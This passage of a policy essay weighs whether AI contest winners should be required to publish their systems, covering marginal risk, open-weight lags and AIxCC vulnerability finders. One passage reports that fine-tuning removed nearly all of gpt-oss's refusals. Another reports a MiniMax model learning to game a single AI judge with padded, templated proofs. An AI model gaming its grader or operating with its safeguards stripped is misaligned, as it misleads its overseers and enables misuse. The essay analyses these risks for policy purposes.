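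OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the company's "High" level in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release, but it published enough of its reasoning for others to criticise, and the study lists many of its own weaknesses.

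### What the test means for contest entries

The cybersecurity result is evidence against a strong version of premise 2. If training directly on hacking exercises barely improved gpt-oss, further training on Olympiad problems probably would not have made it much better at hacking. But OpenAI had already given the model extensive RL training before the experiment, so it may already have made most of the easy gains. A contest team that starts with a less thoroughly trained model has more room to improve it, in harmful subjects as well as useful ones.

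The kinds of mistakes the model made are less reassuring, because agentic contests reward teams for fixing them. Wallace and colleagues found that most had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, wasted time on slow commands, used its tools badly and abandoned promising approaches too early. An ARC-AGI-3 agent has to pursue a goal for hours without losing track of what it has learned, and Frieder's system does this with persistent files and training on recorded agent sessions.

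Wallace and colleagues also say that their own scaffold was simple, and that earlier work had got better results from systems that track their progress and divide the work among several agents. A contest entry that contains no security knowledge might therefore still help an attacker, by making a model that has this knowledge more persistent. This seems the strongest route from a reasoning contest to a harmful use, though it still needs a direct test. Systems built specifically to find software flaws, as in AIxCC, don't depend on skills transferring from another task.

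The results also date from August 2025. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, so a score of zero on OpenAI's simulated networks is very weak evidence of how a model from late 2026 would do there. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued, and that a series of releases could get there without any single one looking like a large step.

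The method will stay useful longer than the verdict. Using it to test Flash-Next would show how dangerous a skilled user could make that model, and testing Frieder's whole system as well would show how much the contest work adds. The second comparison would need more than one scaffold, because a system tuned for puzzles might do badly on a simulated network until somebody spent a few days adapting it, and an attacker would have time to do that.

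### Refusals after publication

Developers train most widely used models to refuse certain requests. When a company runs the model itself, it can also watch for misuse, close accounts and correct mistakes. Once people have their own copies, the company can do none of this, so the refusals have to work without those safeguards.

Refusals are easy to remove from open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0% while keeping its performance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Other researchers had already shown that people can undo the safety training of open-weight models, and "uncensored" versions of several models were available online. An attacker may not need the skill to remove the refusals, since someone else may already have posted a model without them.

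Testing only the released version of a model can understate the danger. On the questions about creating biological threats, the original gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version did better than the experts. Part of that improvement came from the new training rather than from removing the refusals.

Premise 4 is therefore true of refusals, and the evidence for it is much stronger than the evidence for premise 2. But it matters less in cybersecurity than it first appears to, because removing a model's refusals makes no difference where the model would have helped anyway. The original gpt-oss never refused in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, and o3 refused only 0.7% of the time. A model can hardly refuse every request to find a weakness in a program, because the people who maintain the program make the same request.

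Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive further training, and developers can leave hazardous material out of the training data. Either would weaken premise 4. Wallace and colleagues treated methods that stop users from retraining a model for certain tasks as still to be developed, so an organiser could not have relied on them in 2025.

### Entries with no safeguards to lose

Some contest systems never had any safeguards. TRM has no way to receive requests, so it cannot refuse them. CompressARC, which came third in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, learns from one puzzle at a time without any pre-training, so it has had no chance to learn hazardous knowledge. For such systems, the loss described in premise 4 cannot occur, and requiring their publication does not reduce safety.

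This reply works because the systems lack dangerous knowledge and cannot act on a computer. A model isn't safe just because it had no safeguards to remove. Alibaba released the base model of NVIDIA's AIMO entry without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, so it may have had few refusals to remove, but it had been trained on a broad body of text before NVIDIA used it. A model like that is safe to publish only if its knowledge or abilities are too limited to make it dangerous, and someone has to test for that.

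Nitarach's entry ran gpt-oss-120b unchanged, so it removed none of the model's safeguards and added no knowledge to it. Any danger from the model itself had existed since OpenAI released it publicly, and the entry could increase that danger only through the prompts and software Nitarach put around the model.

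## Added risk: what does publication change if similar models are already public?

Publishing a dangerous contest entry may do little harm if people can already download something just as good. An organiser therefore needs to know a release's added risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could do without it. Researchers often call this marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it:

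1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what money and skill.
2. Estimate how much of that harm already happens without open models.
3. List the defences already in place.
4. Look for evidence that open models make things worse, given the existing harm and defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with any increase.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The answer at step 4 depends on what the open model is compared with. A model that only repeats facts about a virus adds no risk if Wikipedia has the same facts. Analysts can also compare an open model with a closed one that a company runs behind safeguards, but then they have to consider how often those safeguards fail.

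Assessing added risk can count for or against open models, as two examples from Kapoor and colleagues show. In early 2024 they judged that open models added little to the risk of criminals finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Someone could adapt an open image model to a particular person and share it with people who had no expertise, and defences looked hard to build.

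They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six may have been right about the danger, but they didn't show that open models had increased it. It is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

To apply these steps to Frieder's ARC coding agent, suppose the threat is a small criminal group that wants an agent to carry out a long computer break-in on its own. The group can already download the Qwen model that Frieder started from, and company networks already have some defences against intruders. Frieder's entry adds the compression, the further training and the agent's saved notes. The added risk is whatever these contribute to a break-in, which could be much less than the danger of the whole system.

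### What an entrant adds to a public model

NVIDIA's 2026 Olympiad system shows how to separate what a release adds from what was already public, because Moshkov and colleagues tested its parts separately. The base model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, was already public, and so was the general method, which DeepSeek had described for an earlier model. The method is to write many proofs, have a model check them, and revise the best ones using the criticisms. NVIDIA added two specially trained versions of the base model, the training data and code, and its own version of this proof search.

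On 30 test problems worth 210 points in total, the search scored 162 with only the unmodified base model, 165 with one of the trained versions and 180 with the other. The full system, which combined all three models and used more computation, scored 188. With the search, the public base model therefore reached 86% of the full system's score. The better trained version gained 18 points over the base model, less than the value of three complete problems, so some of that gain may be luck.

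A scaffold can add more than training does. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares models on the 2026 Olympiad in two scaffolds, the model maker's own coding agent and a system called AutoFyn. With AutoFyn, the score of GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from 20.7 to 32.0 out of 42, past the gold-medal cutoff of 29, with no change to its weights. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger closed model, gained only 2.0 points. The scaffold could not give a model abilities it lacked, since none of the weaker models solved Problem 3 in any of 18 runs.

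An organiser that checks only whether the base model is already public could therefore miss most of what is new. GLM 5.2 evidently had the ability to win a gold medal before anyone put it in AutoFyn, but people who had only downloaded the weights didn't have a gold-medal system.

### Do recipes matter more than weights?

A model's weights lose value as better models come out, but people can apply a good recipe to the better models. DeepSeek's method spread this way when NVIDIA used its search loop and most of its reward design, the rules for scoring proofs during training, on a different company's model less than a year later. NVIDIA also used one DeepSeek model to write its training proofs and another to help choose problems of the right difficulty, so published weights can become part of the recipe for the next model.

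Others can also learn from a published recipe which mistakes to avoid. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how training went wrong at the Chinese company MiniMax when a single AI judge scored the proofs. The model learned to write proofs that the judge scored highly, but they grew to about three times their original length, more than 80% followed the same template, and they used phrases like "it can be shown" in place of the hard step. For its next model, MiniMax used three judges and counted only the lowest score. That model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 Olympiad problems.

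Nearly all of that lesson also applies outside mathematics, because anyone training a model on a task that a computer can't check automatically faces the same problem. Some of those tasks are harmful.

But few groups can use such a recipe at full scale. NVIDIA's reinforcement learning run used 1,088 GPUs across 272 machines. An organisation that can afford this could probably work out much of the recipe itself. A small group with little skill gains more from finished weights, which it can use immediately. Recipes have more effect on how soon the next, stronger model appears. Scaffolds fit neither case neatly, because they are very easy to copy and often work with a new model straight away.

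### A rough estimate

The simplest way to put a number on added risk is to ask how much earlier people get the ability:

added harm ≈ *h* × *m*

Here *h* is the expected harm for each month the system is public, and *m* is the number of months until someone else would have published an equivalent.

The figures in these examples are invented. Suppose that each month a contest entry is public, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that someone uses it to cause $100 million of damage. Then *h* is $50,000. If the entry is two months ahead of other public releases, publishing it adds $100,000 of expected harm. If an equally dangerous entry is twelve months ahead, publishing it adds $600,000.

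Nobody knows *m* in advance, and relying on its most likely value can give the wrong estimate of harm. If there is an 80% chance that an equivalent appears in two months and a 20% chance that it takes twelve, the average wait is four months, so the expected harm is $200,000, double what an organiser would get by assuming two months.

The benefits of publishing follow the same formula. If researchers gain $80,000 a month from having the system, a two-month lead is worth $160,000 to them and a twelve-month lead $960,000. In both cases the benefit is 1.6 times the harm, so the length of the lead changes the size of both but not whether the benefit exceeds the harm. An organiser that dismisses the risk because others will soon publish something similar has to discount most of the benefit for the same reason. The exception is anything the other releases would not provide, such as the training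 data or a way to check that the winner deserved the prize.

Publishing the recipe can also make later models appear sooner. Suppose a stronger open model appears one month earlier as a result, and it causes $1 million of expected harm a month. Publishing the recipe then adds $1 million of expected harm, ten times as much as releasing the two-month entry's own weights. The stronger model's benefits also arrive a month earlier.

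### What the estimate leaves out

The formula doesn't account for publication being permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that hosting sites can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but that determined people can still find copies elsewhere. This matters most when the tests before release missed something. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system will cause $2 million of harm a month. A company running it on its own computers might notice and shut it down after a month, for an expected loss of $100,000. If the company had published it and no equivalent appeared for a year, the expected loss would be $1.2 million.

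The harm per month is also unlikely to stay constant. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can act before everyone has the same ability without the safeguards. If defenders are already preparing, the first months after an early release are the most dangerous, and a yearly average will understate the harm from a two-month lead.

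Small increases also add up. If each of ten successive releases raises monthly harm by 5% over the one before, monthly harm ends up 63% higher, even though each release seems to add little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning about judging each release separately.

Some harm may not be counted at all. Suppose two companies could each publish a similar dangerous model, and nobody else could do so for a year. Each expects the other to publish within two months, so each concludes that its own release would add at most two months of harm. Once the first has published, the second adds nothing. Their estimates therefore total at most two months of harm, although together they have caused twelve.

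Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only risks people have already thought of. It also doesn't compare risks with benefits or account for the downsides of not releasing a model, so an organiser can't rely on it alone to decide whether to require publication.

### How far behind are open models?

The research institute Epoch AI has estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. It rose to six months when the open model had to score higher than the closed model it was catching.

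Later estimates for particular abilities are mostly longer, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the UK institute's tests show.

| Ability | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Short hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 5 months | AISI |
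| Attacks on simulated networks, mid-2026 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

These figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Closed companies also don't release some of their best models, so the real frontier may be further ahead. AISI's figures may instead be too high, because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open models.

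These lags measure how long open models take to match closed ones, whereas the organiser needs *m*, the time other open models would take to match the contest entry. The lags still suggest a rough ceiling for *m*. If an entry is no better than the best closed model, and open developers keep up their usual pace, an open equivalent should appear within about four to seven months. An entry a full year ahead of other open models would have to be well beyond the closed models, or good at something open developers weren't working on.

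By October 2026, DeepSeek's ordinary open-weight model had scored far higher than NVARC's winning ARC entry of November 2025, so NVARC's lead in raw ability lasted eleven months at most and probably much less. But NVARC's system was cheap to run, which can matter to people who couldn't afford a larger one.

### Open-weight models at the Olympiad

The lag most relevant to AIMO is in Olympiad mathematics. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal level in July 2025, scoring 35 out of 42. About four months later, DeepSeek reached gold-medal level too, though not necessarily the same score, with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model anyone could download. The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble* reports that the model also scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90.

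By the 2026 Olympiad, open-weight models had almost caught up. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave the problems to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in a scaffold they published. One copy of the model wrote a proof, another reviewed it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and the first revised it. The system could also look up results from earlier proofs. It solved all six problems, and a proof checker accepted every solution. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved all six in the same scaffold.

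The evidence for very cheap systems is weaker. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, reports in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff, for about 12 cents. Cline made several attempts, kept the best score on each problem, and used other AI models as graders. Official graders gave NVIDIA's system 30 points where AI graders would have given it about 32, with the whole difference on Problems 3 and 6. DeepSeek V4 Flash got five of its 30 points on those two problems, and a similar overestimate there would mean its true score was below the gold cutoff.

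More such models may be released. The Chinese social media company RedNote scored a perfect 42 with its model dots-note-3.0. In *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, Chen (2026) reported in July that the company planned to release it openly "in the near future".

### "It is already out there"

The best argument for publishing in these conditions is that withholding a system protects nobody if an equivalent is free to download, because a competent attacker will use the equivalent. Withholding also deprives honest users of the system. In July 2024, the US government's telecommunications agency took a similar view, recommending watching for new risks from open-weight models without restricting those then available (NTIA, 2024). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also accepts that openness may be worth the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous,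 depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

The obvious objection is that this argument would justify every next step. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the one after it, so developers could reach a very dangerous model without ever publishing one that looked much more dangerous than the last. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy in several countries, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when advanced models are safe to publish. Without one, the baseline argument has no stopping point. NTIA's advice was more limited because it covered the systems of 2024 and came with a call for monitoring.

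Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, wants a fixed limit instead. He told The Next Web, in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". Such a limit would stop the gradual drift. But an organiser that adopted it after others had published the capability would lose the benefits of openness and prevent very little harm.

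How to measure the added risk depends partly on who is deciding. A contest organiser can't make DeepSeek or Alibaba withhold their models, so it makes sense for it to measure the difference its own rule makes. A government, or a group of developers acting together, can change what everyone publishes and should count the combined effect.

But organisers' prizes fund some of the systems that later become the baseline. NVARC, for example, won ARC Prize with an improved version of an earlier prize-winner's design. An organiser that runs a contest every year should therefore compare the latest winner both with last year's winner and with what would have been public if it had never run a contest.

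### Concentrated control as a risk

Many supporters of open models think private control is dangerous too. If a few companies own all the strongest models, they decide who can use them and for what, and they can change or withdraw them at will. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a developer should not decide alone what its model may do when so many people depend on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models could concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept the weights private, although it also says that open-weight models have greater potential for misuse.

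On this view, the permanence of a release is an advantage. When DeepSeekMath-V2 came out, Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, welcomed a model with "no company or government to take it back", Newswav reported. AISI also considers it a benefit that a provider can't change or discontinue a model people have downloaded. The developer can't cut off a hospital or a rival that uses the model, but it also can't correct a dangerous release.

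The argument that openness spreads power is strongest for open models as a whole. If similar models are already public, one more contest entry does little to spread power, just as it adds little risk. People also need chips to run open weights. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to change how few companies supply computing hardware, and NVIDIA's Olympiad system needs a lot of that hardware.

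Contest rules can make more difference by requiring the training data and code that most open-weight developers keep back. Publishing these lets more groups make their own models instead of depending on a handful of companies to keep releasing new ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise counts spreading power beyond a few countries and laboratories among the benefits of openness, and says those benefits depend on how much a developer shares. But the data and code are also the parts of a release most likely to speed up the arrival of stronger and more dangerous models. People who fear concentrated power will therefore want contests to require them, over the objections of people who fear misuse.

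A team could also publish only part of its system. NTIA notes that a company can build a closed product on an open base model. Similarly, a contest entrant could keep a risky addition private while everyone continues to use the public base model.

### What this means for AIMO

When AIMO launched in 2023, a public model that could win Olympiad gold might have been well ahead of anything else people could download. Several public systems can now do it, so *m* is close to zero for this ability. Requiring the eventual grand prize winner to publish would therefore add very little risk by making gold-medal mathematics available.

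The requirement would also achieve less than AIMO originally hoped, because the kind of model the prize was meant to produce is already public. The main remaining benefits would be details that other developers leave out, especially the training data and recipe, and a system that ordinary researchers can afford to run. These are also the parts AIMO should examine most carefully before publication, because a recipe that makes a small model much better at long, difficult work could be new even if public models already match its Olympiad score.

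The low estimate applies only to Olympiad mathematics. The winner might also be unusually good at something else, such as running for hours as a coding agent. AIMO would have to compare that ability separately with what is already public. AIMO would also need a new estimate if it moved to research mathematics, where First Proof (2026) found that its open-weight entrant solved none of ten problems. A publishable system that solved most of them could be many months ahead of anything else people can download.

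## The hardest case: systems that find software vulnerabilities

A system that wins a mathematics or puzzle contest would help an attacker only if its skills carried over to breaking into computers. The skills of systems built for DARPA's AIxCC are directly relevant, because the contest asked teams to find security flaws in real software. DARPA also required all seven finalists to publish their systems. The dispute is over whether publication helps the people who attack software more than the people who maintain it.

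A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker crash it, read its data or take control of it. Finding one helps both attackers, who can exploit it, and maintainers, who can fix it. Writing a patch, a code change that removes the mistake, mainly helps maintainers. Attackers can still learn something by comparing the old code with the new, but the patch protects everyone who installs it. The argument for publishing AIxCC's systems therefore depends heavily on how well they write patches.

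### How the systems find and fix flaws

Most finalists combined fuzzing, program analysis and language models. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. It needs few resources and no understanding of the code, but random changes seldom produce a valid PDF or a correctly compressed file, so parts of the program can go untested. Program analysis examines the code, for instance by tracing which functions receive data from outside the program. Language models can read the code, pick out likely mistakes and write short scripts that build an input to trigger each one.

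*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the code of all seven systems and found that most teams used the results of each technique to help the others. The fuzzer used a model's failed attempts as good starting points, and the model used the fuzzer's records to see which code no input had reached. A successful search ends in a "proof of vulnerability", an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. To write a patch, a model looks for the cause of the crash and edits the code. The system then rebuilds the program, checks that the same input no longer crashes it and usually runs the project's own tests. If a check fails, the model tries again.

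To turn a crash into a working attack, someone still has to find a way to use it to steal data or run commands, and AIxCC gave no points for that. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, teams did write attacks on one another's programs.

AIxCC's scoring favoured repair, with up to six points for a patch and up to two for a proof of vulnerability. Late submissions earned as little as half. Teams could gain up to seven more points by correctly linking a proof, a patch and an outside bug report to the same flaw, but they lost points for a wrong link. The organisers also multiplied each challenge's score by 1 − (1 − *r*)^4, where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. The penalty is negligible at 90% accuracy and only about 6% at 50%. Such a small penalty encouraged teams to experiment, but one bad report for every good one would be a much heavier burden than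 6% suggests for a volunteer maintainer who has to read them all.

### What the final showed

In the scored round, the systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws in 24 real open-source programs. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that the language models could not rely on memorised answers.

Together the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found only 37% of the planted flaws. No single system in the final came close to the combined total, and the one from Trail of Bits found 28 flaws and applied 19 patches (Trail of Bits, 2025). The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million.

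The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches for them, while Zhang and colleagues counted 25 flaws and 12 patches. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers later reproduced 27 issues, but some did not matter for security. One project, for example, warns users to expect the kind of errors the systems had reported.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, which is hard to reconcile with the winner's spending. Team Atlanta used 87% of its $85,000 computing allowance and 59% of its $50,000 in model credits, or about $103,000 in total. Even if the other six teams had spent nothing, the seven teams would have averaged more than $250 each per challenge, so DARPA must have counted costs or tasks differently.

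Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the systems added to existing tools. An ordinary fuzzer, running under ideal conditions, could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The contest systems found 22 that it could not, mostly because language models could work out complicated input formats and conditions in the code. Since anyone can already download a fuzzer, these 22 better indicate what an attacker could gain from publication.

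The patches were less dependable than the discoveries. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were accurate, but only 32% of Theori's and 23% of those from All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, the team behind the FuzzingBrain system. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) describes later research in which people reviewed 630 AI-written patches that had passed every automated check and found that 20–40% were wrong. Some such patches hide the crash without removing its cause, and others change what the program does. Anyone can confirm a crash by running the input again, but confirming a patch often takes an expert. Vulnerability discovery, which helps both attackers and defenders, is therefore easier to use than patching, which mainly helps defenders.

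### After publication

Four teams released their systems on 8 August 2025, the day DARPA announced the results. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* now links to the code of all seven systems, along with the challenges and much of the contest's own software.

For months, few outsiders could use the seven systems. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined them more than half a year after the final and judged them "largely unusable outside their original teams". The systems depended on the contest's cloud platform, which the organisers had shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and could not run anywhere else. Three other teams had produced standalone versions and a fourth had written a guide to running its system locally, so the judgement is a little harsh on those four teams.

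Chin and colleagues built a common framework, also called OSS-CRS, and moved the main bug-finding parts of Team Atlanta's system into it. The work took roughly eight person-days. On a single machine, with $50 of model credits for each program, the adapted system found ten new bugs in eight open-source programs. Maintainers had fixed three by the time the paper appeared. But most of the researchers were at Georgia Tech, which had been part of Team Atlanta, so the result does not show how easily an outside team could have done the same.

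The systems were hard to run, which had also kept attackers from using them, though nobody had intended this as a safeguard. OSS-CRS makes them much easier for everyone to run. It also lets users change the language model by editing a settings file. Nearly all the finalists had relied entirely on commercial models, but an OSS-CRS user can substitute an open-weight model on a private machine, where no company monitors its use. The same published code will find more flaws as better models appear, so an organiser cannot judge the danger of such a release only by how the system performed in the contest.

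The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, now hosts OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain and has accepted a third tool. Woeste reports that the FuzzingBrain team has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects; nine have fixes and eight more are being fixed. Another finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, found 12 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and related software, and ten elsewhere.

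These results are useful, but they come from the original teams, which did not need a public licence to run their own systems. DARPA also paid them for this work, offering up to $1.4 million after the final to finalists that found and fixed flaws in important software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects by March 2026 and earned $830,000. In the first year, that money probably did more for defence than the release requirement did. The requirement's clearer benefits were the research by Zhang and Chin and their colleagues, and a set of tools that OpenSSF can maintain if the teams lose interest.

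Operators of critical infrastructure, whom DARPA particularly wanted to help, have been slow to adopt the tools. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some did not understand how the systems would work on their equipment, and others could not get permission to use them.

It is much harder to establish whether attackers have used the published systems. Woeste and Cybersecurity Dive describe only defensive uses, but neither was investigating attacks. Even a careful search that found no misuse would prove little, because attackers have no reason to reveal which tool found a flaw and the attack rarely shows it. If investigators could trace one in twenty such attacks to a published system, there would be a 36% chance (0.95^20) that twenty attacks would all go untraced.

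### When does publishing help defenders more?

Software companies have long argued with security researchers over whether to publish flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing dangerous knowledge reduces the harm from misuse. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, an early text generator that OpenAI had released in stages. Critics had used arguments from computer security to say OpenAI should have published everything at once.

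In their account, publication helps attackers who can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have had it. It makes the most difference to those skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Defenders benefit if the knowledge is new to them too, publication brings more people to work on a solution, a good solution exists, and it can spread easily to everyone who needs it.

Software flaws often meet these conditions. Attackers may well find a flaw themselves, programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, and many computers install updates automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 case in which a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research is more likely to worsen security than publishing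 software flaws is. Much AI misuse exploits social habits that can't be patched, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

AIxCC falls between their cases. A researcher who finds one flaw can warn the software's maker and publish after the patch is ready. But publishing a system that finds flaws lets anyone search any program, and nobody can warn the makers about flaws that no one has found yet. Each flaw can still be fixed with a software patch, which favours defence.

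The answer under their other conditions is mixed. Ordinary fuzzers can already find about half of the contest's flaws, which limits what attackers gain. The biggest gain would go to criminals who could spend a few weeks adapting the code but could never have written it. Defenders gain a tool that suggests patches, but they don't always have enough people to review them. Chin and colleagues note that the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers.

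The remaining question is speed. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker and a maintainer start looking for the same flaw on the same day. Finding it takes 60 days without an AI system and one day with it. The attacker then needs five days to build an attack. The maintainer needs 14 days to write a patch, or one day with the system. Users take another 30 days to install the patch.

| Who uses the AI system | Attack ready | Patch installed | Days exposed |
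|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 65 | Day 104 | 39 |
| Both sides | Day 6 | Day 32 | 26 |
| Only the attacker | Day 6 | Day 104 | 98 |

If both sides use the system, users are exposed for less time, although the attacks come much sooner. If only attackers use it, the period of exposure more than doubles. Publication therefore relies on maintainers adopting the system about as readily as attackers do, and the slow uptake among infrastructure operators makes that look less likely. The system also doesn't speed up installation, which takes nearly all of the defenders' time in the second row. If maintainers could use the system for 26 days before anyone else, the exposure in that row would disappear.

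### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Maintainers and attackers were in a race of this kind in October 2026, over two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. The flaws became known as PHP2Shell, and at least one let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

PHP's developers had known about that flaw since a security audit in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) recounts why they had not fixed it. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and each possible fix threatened to break existing software or cause other problems. The few people who understood that part of the code were busy, and work on a fix stopped and restarted for months. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that a research team called Calif then used AI to help build working attacks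 from bugs that earlier researchers had thought unexploitable. A review by AI companies raised the alarm in August.

The developers planned to release patches on 22 October. News of the flaw leaked on 20 October through a forum post, screenshots and then public confirmation from a security company, so they released the patches on the 21st. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, found that the leaked information was right about how serious the flaw was but wrong about most of the details people needed to protect themselves.

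*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did. After the alarm was raised, the developers needed about two months to release patches, and somebody else learned of the flaw in that time. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches and three days before the leak.

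Installing the patches was also a problem. Operators spent the first day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. Arghire (2026) points out in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers were running outdated versions. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they dealt with the problem.

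The feared mass break-ins did not happen. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that some attacks succeeded, though not on a mass scale. In December, Irei was still asking whether the security industry had overreacted (2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*).

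Defenders did act quickly once the patches existed. But the German government's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had found the flaws harder to exploit than expected, so luck may have mattered as much as speed. An easier attack on 17 October would have come before any patches were available.

The case also shows the limits of systems like AIxCC's. PHP's developers did not need help finding the 2024 flaw, but they did need to know that it was dangerous, and a crashing input would not have shown that. They also had to choose a fix that would not break other people's software. An AIxCC system checks a patch against the project's own tests, which might not reveal that the patch breaks someone else's extension. AI removed the difficulty of building a working attack, which was the attacker's main obstacle, but it could do much less to help the maintainers agree on a repair, which was their main obstacle.

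### The opposite choice

Anthropic took the opposite approach with Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding vulnerabilities. The company said the model was too dangerous to release publicly and restricted access to it. A company that controls access can let defenders use a model first, which gives them the head start they needed in the invented example.

Former AIxCC finalists played down Mythos. Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that it was "very cool" but that "this is the world that we’ve been living in for a while now". Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits said that companies might spend $50,000 to $75,000 searching their code with Claude and get little useful information. The finalists' tools are much cheaper to run, which matters to a small utility or a volunteer who maintains a program. When access to a model is restricted, they may have to wait for a company to select them.

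If the finalists are right that open tools can do similar work, restricting Mythos protects people less than Anthropic hopes. But Theori sells a flaw-finding service, and neither Nighswander nor Brunson offered a direct comparison of the systems. If Mythos is far better, as Anthropic's caution implies, the success of AIxCC's tools is poor evidence that publishing a model like Mythos would be safe.

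In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

By Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions, this weakness is closer to the master key than to an ordinary software flaw. It lies in the mathematics, so fixing one program does not help the others that use the same algorithm, and everyone has to switch to a different algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong and have plenty of engineers, aim to finish switching in the first half of 2027. A hospital or a small bank will probably take longer. Announcing only that a weakness exists gives defenders a reason to hurry without telling attackers how to exploit it, but outsiders cannot check the methods or see which of their systems are most exposed.

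Withholding the methods would achieve little if the companies published the models that found them, because other people could use the same models to find the weaknesses again. The same is true of any published system that finds software vulnerabilities. Its developer can report the known flaws privately, but once the system is published, other people could use it to find flaws that nobody has reported yet.

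### Would AIxCC's rule suit a stronger system?

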